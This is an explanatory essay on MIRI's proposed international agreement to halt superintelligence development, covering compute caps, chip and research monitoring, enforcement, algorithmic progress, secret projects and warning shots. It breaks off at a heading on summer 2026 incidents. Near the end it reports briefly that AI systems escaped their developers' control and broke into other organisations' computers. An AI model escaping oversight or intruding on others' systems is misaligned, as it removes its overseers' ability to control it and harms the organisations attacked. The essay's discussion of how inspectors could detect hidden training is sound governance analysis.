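To keep developers from evading the cap on training by hiding chips, the agreement would require countries to put every cluster with the capacity of more than 16 H100s under monitoring at a declared site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. Each country would have 120 days to find its clusters, register them and move them to declared sites, and would update the register at least every 90 days. A broken chip would count as a working one until officials certified that it had been destroyed.

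Companies could still own their chips. A large data centre could stay where it was and let inspectors in. The owners of a smaller cluster might have to move it into a larger data centre and use it remotely, as many companies already do when they rent computing power.

Scher and colleagues chose a limit of 16 partly because lower limits are harder to enforce. They think intelligence agencies can probably find a site with 10,000 chips, are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. In their appendix, they don't expect countries to register the smallest clusters until the second year, which is hard to reconcile with the 120-day deadline. The delay may matter less than it seems because most AI chips are in a small number of large facilities, where monitoring could begin on the first day.

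Members would also track new chips from the factory to their final site. A factory that inspectors couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Members could normally buy chips from each other, but the United States and China would both have to approve any sale of chipmaking machines. Otherwise, a country could join, build its own chip industry, and leave.

Countries outside the agreement could normally buy neither. Scher and colleagues see this as an incentive to join, like the Non-Proliferation Treaty's offer of peaceful nuclear technology to countries that give up nuclear weapons. Taiwan, where TSMC makes most AI chips, would be harder to include because China would be unlikely to accept it as an ordinary member. Taiwan is also not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it lets the IAEA inspect its nuclear sites under an arrangement with the United States. Scher and colleagues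 suggest a similar arrangement for AI.

Inspectors would check what the chips at the declared sites were doing. With 2025 methods, chips that train a model have to exchange much more data than chips that run a finished one. A data centre with slow connections between its chips could therefore run an existing version of ChatGPT but would struggle to train a new one. Inspectors could also install cameras, measure the site's power use, and repeat some of the declared work to check whether the operator had described it truthfully. If they still couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off.

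Military and intelligence sites could have less intrusive inspections. This would make governments more likely to accept the agreement, but these sites are also where they could most easily hide a secret project.

### Limits on research

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed to reach a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, matching a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take 10²² FLOP, the amount that needs no approval, in a little over four years.

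The agreement would therefore restrict research on much better or cheaper ways to train general-purpose AI, and on ways to spread training across scattered computers. It would also restrict work on more efficient AI chips and better ways to manufacture them. Officials would classify each project as "controlled" or "banned". Researchers could continue controlled work under supervision, but nobody could carry out, fund, teach or publish banned work. Research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis or new materials, could continue.

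Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea. The closest precedent they cite is the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes information about building nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produces it, even outside government. Whether this rule is compatible with the US constitution's protection of free speech is unsettled. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine from publishing the "secret" of the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could decide.

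Inspectors would have to monitor people because they can't count ideas. They could interview researchers, track where they worked, and place auditors in organisations that used to do AI research. The team estimates that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development. Governments could also pay AI researchers to do other work. After the Cold War, an international centre gave Soviet nuclear scientists peaceful work so that they would not sell their knowledge to countries that wanted a bomb.

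### How the United States and China would govern the agreement

An Executive Council would be in charge of the agreement, setting policy and paying for it. At first its only members would be the United States and China, which could add others. The Council could act only if all its members agreed.

A Coalition Technical Body would handle the daily work of keeping the register of chips, maintaining the list of approved training techniques and testing new models to see whether the limits were still safe. In an emergency, its director-general could change a limit immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it. Either power could veto the body's decisions.

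The body would coordinate inspections and collect information, and it would have to give the United States and China everything it learned. Each country would also make its own checks, using satellites, intelligence agencies and whatever other means it had, so neither would have to trust an international agency or the other's word. The American-Soviet missile treaties worked similarly, in that each side checked for itself that the other was complying.

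Other countries could join, raise complaints and suggest changes, but they would have no vote on the Council unless the Council admitted them. Scher and colleagues argue that this reflects who leads in AI, and they think a small Council would decide faster. They expect most other countries to follow once the two powers agree. But countries such as France or India might not like rules that two other countries could rewrite at any time.

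### Inspections and force

Any member could ask for a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a site where it suspected a violation. The host country would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours of the Council's approval, and could face at most 20 such inspections a year. The idea comes from the Chemical Weapons Convention.

The Council has to approve a challenge inspection unanimously. As long as the United States and China are its only members, either can block an inspection of its own territory or a formal finding that it has broken the agreement. Refusing an inspection would look suspicious, but inspectors still could not enter. The other power would then have to rely on its own spies and on whistleblowers, to whom members would promise protection and asylum.

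Under Article XII, a member with credible evidence that anyone is trying to build superintelligence could also act alone by taking "Protective Actions". Except in an emergency, it would first have to try measures such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. If these failed, it could sabotage the project through a cyberattack, seize the chips or bomb the data centre. It would have to explain publicly what it was attacking and what would make it stop. It could not use the attack to take territory or overthrow a government. The Council would review the action afterwards, and other members would promise not to treat a proper one as aggression.

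This is the airstrike proposal from the TIME article with a legal procedure added and the remarks on risking a nuclear exchange removed. Scher and colleagues, like Yudkowsky, say they are explicit because a clear threat deters better than a vague one. Their precedents include Stuxnet, a computer worm that wrecked Iranian centrifuges in 2010, and the Israeli and American airstrikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025.

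Those cases involved strong countries attacking a weaker one. The procedure may be credible against a small country that starts a secret project. China seems less likely to accept an American strike on a Chinese data centre, or the United States a Chinese strike on an American one, because both had signed a promise not to call it aggression. Between the two powers, the threat of a strike would probably work only if neither ever had to carry it out.

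### Leaving or ending the agreement

A country could withdraw after giving 12 months' notice. During that year it would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. If it later tried to build superintelligence, the remaining members could still use force against it. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires only 90 days' notice, and Scher and colleagues found no clear precedent for making a country give up so much when it leaves.

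They also acknowledge that North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its nuclear programme despite sanctions. A government that leaves the agreement to build superintelligence has little reason to hand over its chips first. The rule would still be useful, because a refusal would give the other countries early warning. For more certainty, the United States and China could install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's clusters, or require new chips to get regular permission from several countries to keep working. The draft requires neither measure.

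The agreement has no end date. Scher and colleagues think the halt might have to last for decades. The full report suggests conditions for ending it, including a record of several years in which alignment researchers solved problems, and broad agreement that their methods would work on a superintelligence. Members would review the agreement every three years.

### What changed from the September draft

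The limits on training and on unmonitored chips are the same in both versions. The main differences are in who governs and who checks.

| Question | September draft treaty | November agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Who sits on the council? | 15 countries | At first, the United States and China |
| How does it decide? | Mostly by majority | Unanimously |
| Who verifies compliance? | Mainly the international agency | Mainly the two powers, with help from the technical body |
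| Who approves runs of 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP? | The agency, whose silence for 30 days counts as approval | American and Chinese inspectors, who must both agree |
| Who can block an amendment? | Any member country | Any council member |

The commentary on the September draft had already explained the drawback of a central agency, which is that governments would have to trust it with a great deal of power and might suspect that its strongest members controlled it. The commentary mentioned a deal between the United States and China as an alternative. The first draft was written for a world in which leaders everywhere had recognised the danger, but the agreement in the second can start with two governments that accept the danger and don't trust each other.

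The change makes an agreement easier to reach, which matters because MIRI used to doubt that states would ever agree. But it also makes some decisions under the agreement harder to make. Under the September version, a majority of the council could have ordered an inspection in the United States or China over that country's objection, but under the November version nobody can.

The restrictions on research also became narrower. The September draft would have restricted all research on kinds of AI other than machine learning, and any improvement to the efficiency of frontier AI. The later text restricts only work that would bring superintelligence substantially closer or undermine inspections. It also adds the list of approved training techniques and drops a suggestion that officials might monitor researchers' "whereabouts" as well as their jobs.

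### A staged path to adoption

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments lacked the political will for such an agreement at the time of writing. MIRI replies in its May 2026 summary that political will for many policies is missing until it suddenly appears. An alarming accident, strong public demand or a better understanding of AI among officials might change governments' minds. Even then, MIRI doesn't expect them to adopt the whole agreement at once, and it describes how the United States and China might work up to it.

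The two countries would begin with a joint promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Both would start tracking AI chips and research at home, sharing limited information, and developing inspection methods. The November report treats this as a continuation of a 2024 understanding between them that limited AI's control over nuclear weapons.

Next, senior officials on both sides would set up secure lines of communication. Each country would regularly tell the other about its most important AI systems and the hardware they ran on, and would give notice of major training runs. Each would then be less likely to mistake the other's progress for preparation for an attack. Companies could still train whatever they liked, apart from any voluntary commitments.

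The two countries would only then negotiate binding limits and jointly test whether they could verify them. They would turn the results into a formal agreement, invite other countries to join, and try to persuade any that refused. The world would use the time to protect critical infrastructure and to work out how to design a superintelligence safely. The November report adds a last stage in which people build one.

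Scher and colleagues call their version of this path "a hypothetical scenario rather than a recommendation", and neither version gives dates. Each stage would make the next easier, because governments that have exchanged small amounts of information may be more willing to admit inspectors. But AI developers would keep advancing through the first two stages, and arms control negotiations can be slow. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated START I on and off for nine years.

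## Could such an agreement be enforced, and for how long?

Governments could probably stop large, open training runs soon after agreeing to do so. They would find it much harder to prevent secret projects, over decades, from building a dangerous AI, because they would have to slow research as well as track chips. MIRI once doubted that anyone could enforce a ban, and thought a ban would only delay the danger anyway. Its governance team now has good answers to much of the doubt about enforcement, but whether a ban would do more than delay the danger still depends on how fast algorithms improve.

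### What inspectors would rely on

A year before MIRI published its draft agreement, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examined how the United States and China could check each other's AI work if each expected the other to cheat. It recommended tracking chips instead of searching for secret data centres, which may be hard to find. Developers are also getting better at spreading one training run over several places. The chip industry is easier to watch because a few companies control it.

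Inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras at each site as soon as countries let them in. New chips could instead transmit their locations, reducing the need for inspections, but engineers would first have to make the chips much harder to tamper with.

Inspectors would also need to know what the chips were doing. An operator could keep a register of its computing, and inspectors could check whether the chip time it left unaccounted for was enough to train a forbidden model. They might check the register's accuracy by repeating some of the declared work, but this would take a data centre that both countries trusted, which Scher and Thiergart called "a tall order". They also thought it would be difficult to recognise training from a chip's power use if the operator tried to disguise it.

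They concluded that countries could probably verify many kinds of agreement, even at short notice, given enough political will. Most of the methods they studied still needed years of development, but inspectors could make up for much of this if countries gave them more access to data centres.

MIRI's researchers have since worked on several of these problems. According to MIRI's summary of its papers for a July 2026 workshop, Robi Rahman and Sabiha Tajdari built software that recognises AI training from measures such as a chip's memory and power use. Naci Cankaya found that inspectors who know how an operator set up its hardware and software can reproduce a model's output exactly, even on different hardware. The operator would then have less room to hide forbidden work behind small differences that look like rounding errors.

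These are research results that no hostile government has tried to defeat. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rated the feasibility of 20 hardware methods and wrote that engineers had barely examined the ones that policy proposals rely on. It is also unlikely to be enough for inspectors to check only the total computing that went into a model, according to *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*.

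Each country would also use its own intelligence agencies to monitor the others. American and Soviet arms treaties allowed this from the 1970s onwards and forbade either side to interfere with it. But spies would have less to look for than they did with missiles. Scher (2026) points out in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that data centres and chips are the only ingredients of AI with much of a physical footprint, and that research takes relatively few chips.

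### What 16 chips can do

The agreement would leave clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored. If each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and a developer achieves 40% of this in practice, 16 chips perform 6.4 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. At that rate, they would reach 10²² FLOP, the most that anyone could use without approval, in about 18 days. They would reach 10²³ in about six months and 10²⁴, the absolute limit, in about five years.

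MIRI's own estimate for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP is two years, because MIRI assumes a faster number format and slightly better use of the chips. In *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, MIRI's governance team calls such a run unprecedentedly long and thinks inspectors might detect it. The team also concedes that inspectors probably can't reliably monitor clusters as small as 16 chips.

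Larger hidden clusters are a much bigger problem. The times below use the same assumptions as the five-year figure.

| Chips working together | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 50 years | 500 years |
| 1,000 | 1 month | 9.5 months | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 1 month | 9.5 months |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 1 month |

A thousand chips would exceed the absolute training limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in a month, and Scher and colleagues were unsure whether intelligence agencies could find a site of that size. So the limit works only if inspectors find nearly all the chips, or if a dangerous AI needs far more than 10²⁴ FLOP.

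Nobody knows how far MIRI's threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP is below the compute needed to train a superintelligence. MIRI calls the threshold a gamble that this much compute will not be enough with the algorithms and data that exist when the agreement begins. The team compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right decision is to brake hard.

### How better algorithms erode the limit

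A limit that is safe today may not be safe in three years, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. If the computing needed falls by a factor *r* each year, it falls a hundredfold in log(100)/log(*r*) years. The table shows how long it would take before a model that now needs 10²⁶ FLOP could be trained within each of the agreement's two limits.

| Yearly fall in computing needed | Until it takes 10²⁴ FLOP | Until it takes 10²² FLOP |
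|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 4.2 years | 8.4 years |
| 6-fold | 2.6 years | 5.1 years |
| 20-fold | 1.5 years | 3.1 years |
| 60-fold | 1.1 years | 2.2 years |

Scher and colleagues used the threefold rate, which comes from models released between 2012 and 2023. In December 2025, Ho and colleagues estimated a rate of about sixfold in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. The highest rate in the table comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). It is for "catch-up" progress, meaning how quickly the compute needed to match an earlier model's ability falls. This kind of progress matters most for a secret project trying to match a frontier model with far fewer chips.

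The title gives the most dramatic of several results. The analysis uses models from 2023 to 2025 to track the smallest amount of computing that had produced a model at each level of ability. That amount fell 60-fold a year by a weighted average of the trends, and 16-fold by the median. The author expected a fall of about 20-fold over the following year, with an 80% chance that it would be between 2-fold and 200-fold. Developers may also have tuned later models more closely to the tests, which would exaggerate the trend.

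This range is very wide, and other researchers are also uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* puts the yearly fall at several-fold and possibly tenfold or more, but notes that different statistical assumptions could change some estimates by almost a factor of ten. Even the slowest rate in the table would use up a hundredfold margin in a little over four years, and MIRI thinks the halt may need to last for decades.

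Kaplan (2026), the chief science officer of Anthropic, has since written in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms have accounted for most of the recent growth in what models can do. He added that most of Anthropic's Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier, and that outsiders had usually overestimated their training compute.

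In *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called this "really bad news" for agreements that depend on monitoring computing power. Another user replied that Kaplan's statement covered most of the year's models, so the largest may have used more. The news is worst for proposals with a limit near 10²⁶ FLOP, which would have allowed much of the progress of 2026. MIRI's limit is a hundred times lower, but MIRI expected governments to take one or two years to adopt the agreement, and each year of delay reduces that margin. At the sixfold rate, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP in November 2026 was equivalent to one of 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP a year earlier, which is more than was used to train DeepSeek-R1, a strong Chinese model of early 2025.

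Governments could lower the limits as algorithms improved, but not indefinitely, because an ordinary home computer would eventually be powerful enough to train a dangerous AI. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor every home computer, and think it would be wrong to try.

They worry even more about progress that comes without warning. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven when it appeared in 2017, equal to around two years of progress at the old rate. A completely different approach to AI might need far less computing from the start, and the agreement would not be robust if such an approach succeeded.

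### Why research is harder to police than chips

MIRI's answer is to restrict the research itself. Scher, who works on MIRI's governance team, guesses that a legal ban would reduce worldwide effort on frontier AI research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. He calls this guess speculative. If progress slowed in proportion, a cut to 10% would slow it from sixfold a year to about 20% a year, and a hundredfold margin would last 26 years instead of 2.6. If effort fell only to a third, the same margin would last about eight years. The length of the halt therefore depends much more on how well governments restrict research than on where they set the limit.

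The approved list of training techniques helps here, because using a newly discovered algorithm in a declared run would reveal the forbidden research behind it. Later research would be dangerous mainly if it were used in runs too small to need approval or on hidden chips.

But the research itself often takes little hardware. Scher cites a study of the innovations behind two recent language models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of those innovations with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s. MIRI estimates from the same study that controls on chips alone would block only around a third of such innovations.

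Researchers must still test promising ideas from small experiments in large ones, where many fail. Some improvements also help large models more than small ones. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* credits the transformer with a 10- to 50-fold gain at large scale, while some other scale-dependent improvements did almost nothing for small models or made them worse. A cap on training would slow this kind of progress by making the large experiments illegal.

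It is hard to say how much a halt would slow algorithmic progress. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) considers the related question of whether AI could rapidly improve itself without more chips. He thinks algorithms' dependence on scale is probably only a small obstacle, based on his guess about how AI companies measure their progress. But his argument assumes that companies keep the computing power they already have. MIRI would cap training far below that level, so the obstacle should be larger under a halt.

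Inspectors can't catch forbidden research until someone defines it. In November 2025, MIRI admitted that it did not yet have a good definition, and Scher's 2026 paper leaves the question to others. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) tried to define the work that makes AI more capable, so that companies could limit the computing they spend on it. They found the boundaries too fuzzy for a perfect definition and preferred to include some harmless work rather than miss some that matters. They also treated work that takes little computing as negligible. That is reasonable for slowing down a large company, but during a long halt, inspectors would struggle to find small experiments.

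Scher lists 28 ways to check that people are obeying the restrictions. Relying on whistleblowers is among the easiest. The US financial regulator already pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Inspectors could work permanently inside former AI laboratories, as American nuclear inspectors have done at power plants since 1978. Other methods are more intrusive or less reliable, including software that monitors researchers' computers, sting operations, and lie detectors, which scientists have not shown to be reliable for screening. Some would be unacceptable in many countries, and Scher says further study may rule some out.

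Such an agreement is easier to enforce while few people can do the research. In its November 2025 post, MIRI guessed that progress in frontier algorithms would slow to about a third of its usual rate if the 500 most important researchers stopped working on it. Governments could plausibly keep track of 500 people. But MIRI assumed that humans were still doing most of the research, and warned that verification would become harder once AI systems took it over.

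That assumption is already weaker. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company was handing a growing share of AI development to AI systems, and that its engineers were producing eight times as much code per quarter as they had in 2021–2025. More code doesn't necessarily mean more progress, and people still direct much of the work. But a government can't interview an AI model copied onto a private computer, and it would have trouble finding out that the copy existed. Scher notes, however, that people would object less to close monitoring of AI systems than of human researchers.

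*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a simple model in which the rate of software progress is proportional to (labour)^0.55 × (research computing)^0.45, where labour can be human or AI. If a halt cut research computing to a tenth and labour stayed the same, progress would fall to about 35% of its earlier rate. But if AI systems did ten times as much work as the human researchers had done, progress would be about 26% faster than before the halt. The real increase would be smaller because AI workers also need chips. Tadepalli concludes that regulators should limit the computing used for research.

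The example also shows why MIRI wants the halt to begin before AI can do most of the research. If a model that capable were released to the public before the halt, secret projects might keep using it for as long as the halt lasts.

### Secret projects

Many people first object that China or the United States would sign the agreement and then cheat. In response, MIRI considers chips and research separately. A member of its governance team guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape monitoring, but expects the number to fall as chips wear out and inspectors find more of them.

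Even at the low end of this range, a project that controlled all 10,000 missing chips and ran them together could perform 10²⁵ operations in a month, about as many as training GPT-4 took. But the chips would probably belong to many owners who didn't know about each other, and intelligence agencies would have a good chance of finding 10,000 chips in one place. A government that planned to cheat from the beginning would be more dangerous, because it could hide chips before the first inspectors arrived.

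The team member thinks the hidden chips would probably be too few to matter, but says this is hard to predict. The stronger part of the argument is about motives. Leaders who believed superintelligence would kill everyone would insist on proof that their rivals had stopped, spend billions on better inspections, and threaten to destroy any data centre whose owner refused inspection. The post calls this "verification at gunpoint". The argument is plausible if both governments are equally frightened. If one has signed mainly to hold back the other, it has more reason to cheat and may not believe the threat.

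After several years, governments might also have no idea how far a secret project could have got. Some people have suggested that inspectors run a small, closely supervised project with as many chips as they think a cheat might have, to see what is possible. MIRI's team member had mixed feelings about this. It resembles the way security companies test their own defences, but it could also mean building the dangerous AI to find out whether somebody else had.

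Inspectors would also have to catch projects that train one model on many small groups of chips in different places. The original agreement already prohibited this, but Rahman concluded that the rule had a loophole. He simulated such projects and found that the cost would discourage developers but not stop a determined one. In response, MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) changes the definition of a cluster to account for memory as well as processing speed. This nearly doubles the cost of cheating and makes a secret network larger and easier to notice.

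The new rule is an improvement, but the team relies more on other defences. Inspectors would already have registered most of the world's chips, and a secret network would need so many technicians that one of them might well report it. These defences are reasonable against a company or a criminal group but weaker against a state, which can threaten its own citizens and keep inspectors away from military sites.

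### Countries that stay out

Countries that signed the agreement would have to deny those that didn't the means to build a superintelligence. MIRI argues that if the United States, China and their close allies all joined, no country outside the group could make state-of-the-art AI chips. The chips outsiders already owned would gradually break or become obsolete.

Members would also give other countries reasons to join. Countries that signed could use the group's data centres for approved purposes, and richer members would help poorer ones pay for monitoring. Those that refused would face trade restrictions and a ban on selling AI services to members. Researchers who moved abroad to continue forbidden work would risk arrest.

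MIRI compares enforcing such an agreement with the treatment of North Korea and Iran. North Korea is a discouraging example for sanctions, but restricting supplies looks more promising for AI, because a frontier training run needs far more advanced parts than a bomb does. North Korea could produce its own nuclear material, but no country can currently make the best AI chips on its own.

In the comments on the November 2025 post about secret projects, a reader asked about drug cartels, which have plenty of money and could buy chips no one was allowed to use any more. A member of MIRI's team expected governments to treat them much like terrorists who want weapons of mass destruction, by blocking chip sales and trying to stop cartels from recruiting the few people with the right skills.

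Countries outside the agreement could still make progress over time by improving algorithms. MIRI thinks a country with few chips would need many years of research to make up for the shortage. This seems right if human researchers have to do the work, but it is less certain if the country can use capable AI models that are already public.

### Does a halt build up unused hardware?

Another old objection to a pause is that chips would pile up while nobody was allowed to train large models with them. When the pause ended, or somebody broke it, developers could train a model far larger than any before. AI might then advance in one jump instead of in smaller steps, leaving nobody time to adapt.

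The reader who asked about cartels assumed that the world would be full of useless chips. MIRI's team member replied that people could keep running existing models under monitoring, so there would still be a strong legal market for chips, though a smaller one than today's. The smaller market should also reduce the build-up of chips, because manufacturers would have less reason to build new factories, and the agreement would limit research on better chips.

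This deals with idle chips but not with a sudden switch to training, since chips used to serve customers can often be used to train new models too. If a country expelled the inspectors and ran 100,000 chips together, it could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about a month, leaving other countries very little time to negotiate, impose sanctions or prepare an attack.

Scher and colleagues discuss how letting people keep their chips would shorten the warning if a country broke the agreement. If governments instead dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, that country might need a decade or more to rebuild them. MIRI's team chose to let people keep their chips because the stricter version would cost far more and be harder to accept. They hope good verification and a willingness to use force will make up for the shorter warning. This is a reasonable compromise for a halt of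 a few years, but the longer the halt lasts, the more a country could do with the same chips.

A planned end to the halt is easier to manage. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) suggests that governments raise the limit on training gradually. The accumulated chips would then come into use in stages, and governments could stop if something went wrong.

### What the delay is for, and how it might end

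MIRI's researchers want the time mainly for alignment research, and some of its leaders want people to enhance human intelligence first. The second plan needs a much longer halt. If it means selecting embryos for high intelligence, it would be about 25 years before the first of them could do research. At the sixfold rate, a hundredfold margin lasts that long only if the restrictions cut progress to about a tenth, which is the top of Scher's speculative range. At the 60-fold rate, they would have to cut it to less than a twentieth. Enhancing adults would be much quicker, if anyone could find a safe way to do it.

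Some people think a short pause would be enough because AI could do the alignment research itself. OpenAI once had a team working towards this, and it remains a key aim of Anthropic's alignment researchers. Scher and colleagues reply that an early AGI might not be able to solve the problem quickly, and that a more capable one would be more dangerous to use. People would also have to trust an AI's work on alignment before they knew how to align it. Scher and colleagues accept that the plan might work, but call it "an irresponsible gamble". During a halt, alignment researchers could still get some help from existing models.

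They also think that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially. Five years is a more realistic aim than several decades, and it would give researchers time to test ideas without a race and governments time to improve inspections. But it would be enough only if alignment turned out to be much easier than MIRI expects.

Somebody would eventually have to decide when it was safe to lift the restrictions. The conditions Scher and colleagues suggest are a strong record in alignment research, agreement among experts, controls against misuse, and a single AI project that the whole world can monitor. Governments might add others about unemployment or the concentration of power.

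There is little precedent for such conditions. Finke examined a group of treaties on weapons and the environment, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Paris Agreement, and found that none specifies when its purpose has been achieved and the whole treaty should end. Most deal instead with what happens when one country wants to leave.

Finke also explains why good conditions are hard to write. Companies that stand to make a great deal of money would try to satisfy the wording of any condition, whether or not AI had become safe. A panel of experts could use its judgement, but governments might not want to give outsiders that power. A fixed date is easy to verify, but companies confident that governments would not renew the agreement could spend the last years preparing to race. He recommends combining these methods. Governments would agree on a fixed period and set up a new organisation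 at the start to work out the conditions for resuming AI development before the period ended.

Finke would let a country leave in extraordinary circumstances after four months' notice, while MIRI asks for twelve. He is thinking of members who discover that an outsider is catching up and want time to stay ahead. MIRI is more worried about what the departing member will build. If MIRI is right about the danger, the longer notice makes more sense, because staying ahead doesn't protect anyone if nobody can control what gets built.

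The halt could also end before anyone has met the conditions. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaders may have to weigh the risk that a secret project will succeed against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building a superintelligence themselves. If alignment research had made no progress by then, their own superintelligence would be just as deadly as the secret project's, and they would do better to try to find that project. If alignment research had made real progress, they might be tempted to build one before the researchers thought it was safe.

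## Has the political will that MIRI doubted appeared?

Some political will has appeared. By autumn 2026, most Americans thought AI was developing too fast, and two members of Congress had proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence. But President Trump opposed international control of AI, and neither the United States nor China had committed to a halt.

In 2022 Nate Soares made the narrower argument that even a frightening AI incident would not make governments act sensibly. In the summer of 2026, AI systems escaped their developers' control and broke into other organisations' computers, so there is now some evidence about whether he was right.

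### Soares's argument from COVID-19

In early 2021, Soares urged people in effective altruism, a movement concerned with doing the most good, to help governments handle biological risks better. He saw the aftermath of COVID-19 as "a practice-run for AI", and by October 2022 he thought governments had failed it.

Soares (2022), in *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much*, used the example of gain-of-function research, in which scientists make a pathogen more infectious or deadly to study it. A pandemic had just killed tens of millions of people and cost trillions of dollars. Yet governments were not close to a worldwide ban on this research, and the American government was still funding some of it. Soares wrote that, despite "valiant effort", people who wanted better policies had achieved "approximately nothing".

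He expected AI to be much harder. Only a few researchers wanted to do gain-of-function work, and no large industry depended on it, but companies stood to make enormous sums from AI. The argument that AI would end in catastrophe was also more abstract. If governments couldn't coordinate after a real pandemic, he saw little reason to expect them to do so after an AI incident.

Soares considered the reply that advisers who worried about pandemics had been too junior, and would have more influence in 20 years. He had some sympathy for this, but thought anyone relying on it had to explain why sensible advisers would be so much more influential in 2041 than in 2021.

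Some readers thought he was drawing too much from one case. They pointed out that governments acted forcefully after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and prepared for the Y2K computer bug before it did any harm. One argued that a government is more likely to act if the danger could affect its leaders personally and a workable response already exists. Another wrote that campaigners usually expect a major reform to take six to ten years, with many failures along the way.

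A defender of Soares replied that AI is a harder problem than any of these, so governments would have to do better than they ever had. The defender quoted Yudkowsky, who accepted that a narrow chip supply chain might help governments control AI, much as the scarcity of uranium helped them control nuclear weapons. But Yudkowsky added that a bomb doesn't make its owner richer, while each more powerful AI may earn more money than the last until one kills everyone, and nobody can predict how capable an AI would have to be to do that.

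The virus example has also become a little weaker since 2022. In May 2025 Trump's executive order *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until officials wrote a new policy. This was one country's decision about its own money, five years after the pandemic began. It suggests that a warning can work after most people have stopped expecting it to, but that's little comfort to anyone who thinks superintelligence is less than five years away.

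### Which AI incidents might change governments' minds?

MIRI's researchers returned to the question on 4 August 2026 in *Warning shots for AI existential risk*. They count a warning shot as successful only if it leads to effective action against superintelligence, and list eight conditions for this.

The event has to be likely enough to happen, and it has to happen while governments can still prevent something worse. People have to feel its effects, and feel them suddenly, because they get used to harm that builds up slowly. It has to surprise them, or they will have no reason to change their beliefs. They have to blame AI, whether or not AI was responsible, and the blame has to make them want less AI development instead of more. Finally, somebody has to have a suitable policy ready.

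The researchers left out the last condition when they assessed five kinds of event, since it depends more on campaigners than on the event.

| Possible event | Why it might alarm people | Why it might not lead to a halt |
|---|---|---|
| A pandemic that someone caused with AI's help | It would be sudden and deadly | Investigators might never connect it to AI, and people might want AI's help to fight it |
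| AI in military command | Commanders would see how powerful AI is | The change is gradual, mostly secret and useful to them |
| Armed robots used by armies or police | Pictures of robots confronting people are frightening | People might blame the police or the manufacturer, and robots can spare soldiers' lives |
| Drone software written by AI | A few drones might defeat a much larger force | Other armies would want the same software |
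| An AI-assisted cyberattack on essential services | It could cut off fuel, power or water | People already expect such attacks, and AI also helps with defence |

The pandemic shows how hard it is to meet all the conditions at once. Nobody has settled where COVID-19 came from, or even where the 1918 influenza began. To blame AI, investigators would have to show that somebody made the pathogen and that an AI system gave important help. The company that ran the system might have deleted the conversation or might prefer to hide it. A careful attacker could also avoid such companies by using a model with public weights.

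Cyberattacks are easier to connect to AI. In 2025 and 2026, attackers used AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, to break into nine Mexican government agencies. The speed of the changes to their code revealed the use of AI. But the researchers expect companies to answer that defenders need AI too, as Anthropic did after attackers misused its Claude model in 2025. If a hostile country attacked the power grid during a crisis, most people would blame that country rather than the technology.

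*Will there be warning shots?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, adds a reason to expect people to learn the wrong lesson. A superintelligence that had turned against people would not make a clumsy mistake that gave them time to shut it down. Any survivable disaster would therefore almost certainly come from a much weaker AI. If a terrorist used one to make a biological weapon, AI companies could argue that bad people were the real danger and that the companies had to hurry to build an AI that could stop the next pandemic.

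MIRI's researchers concluded in 2026 that there may well be no warning shot that produces an appropriate response. Soares had made almost the same forecast, but took it as a reason for people to rely less on governments. The researchers instead argue that governments should act now, without waiting for an incident.

They are also less pessimistic about governments than Soares, who thought governments had shown that they respond badly even to a clear warning. The later framework suggests that the response depends partly on the kind of event and on whether a good policy is ready, which campaigners can influence. The researchers also consider a slower route, in which several incidents, changes in public debate and imperfect laws add up to effective control, but they don't know whether there is time for it.

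If a disaster would probably not persuade governments, MIRI's arguments alone might seem even less likely to. MIRI can answer that the public debate changed a great deal in 2023 without a disaster, though that change did not require governments to give anything up.

### The incidents of summer 2026

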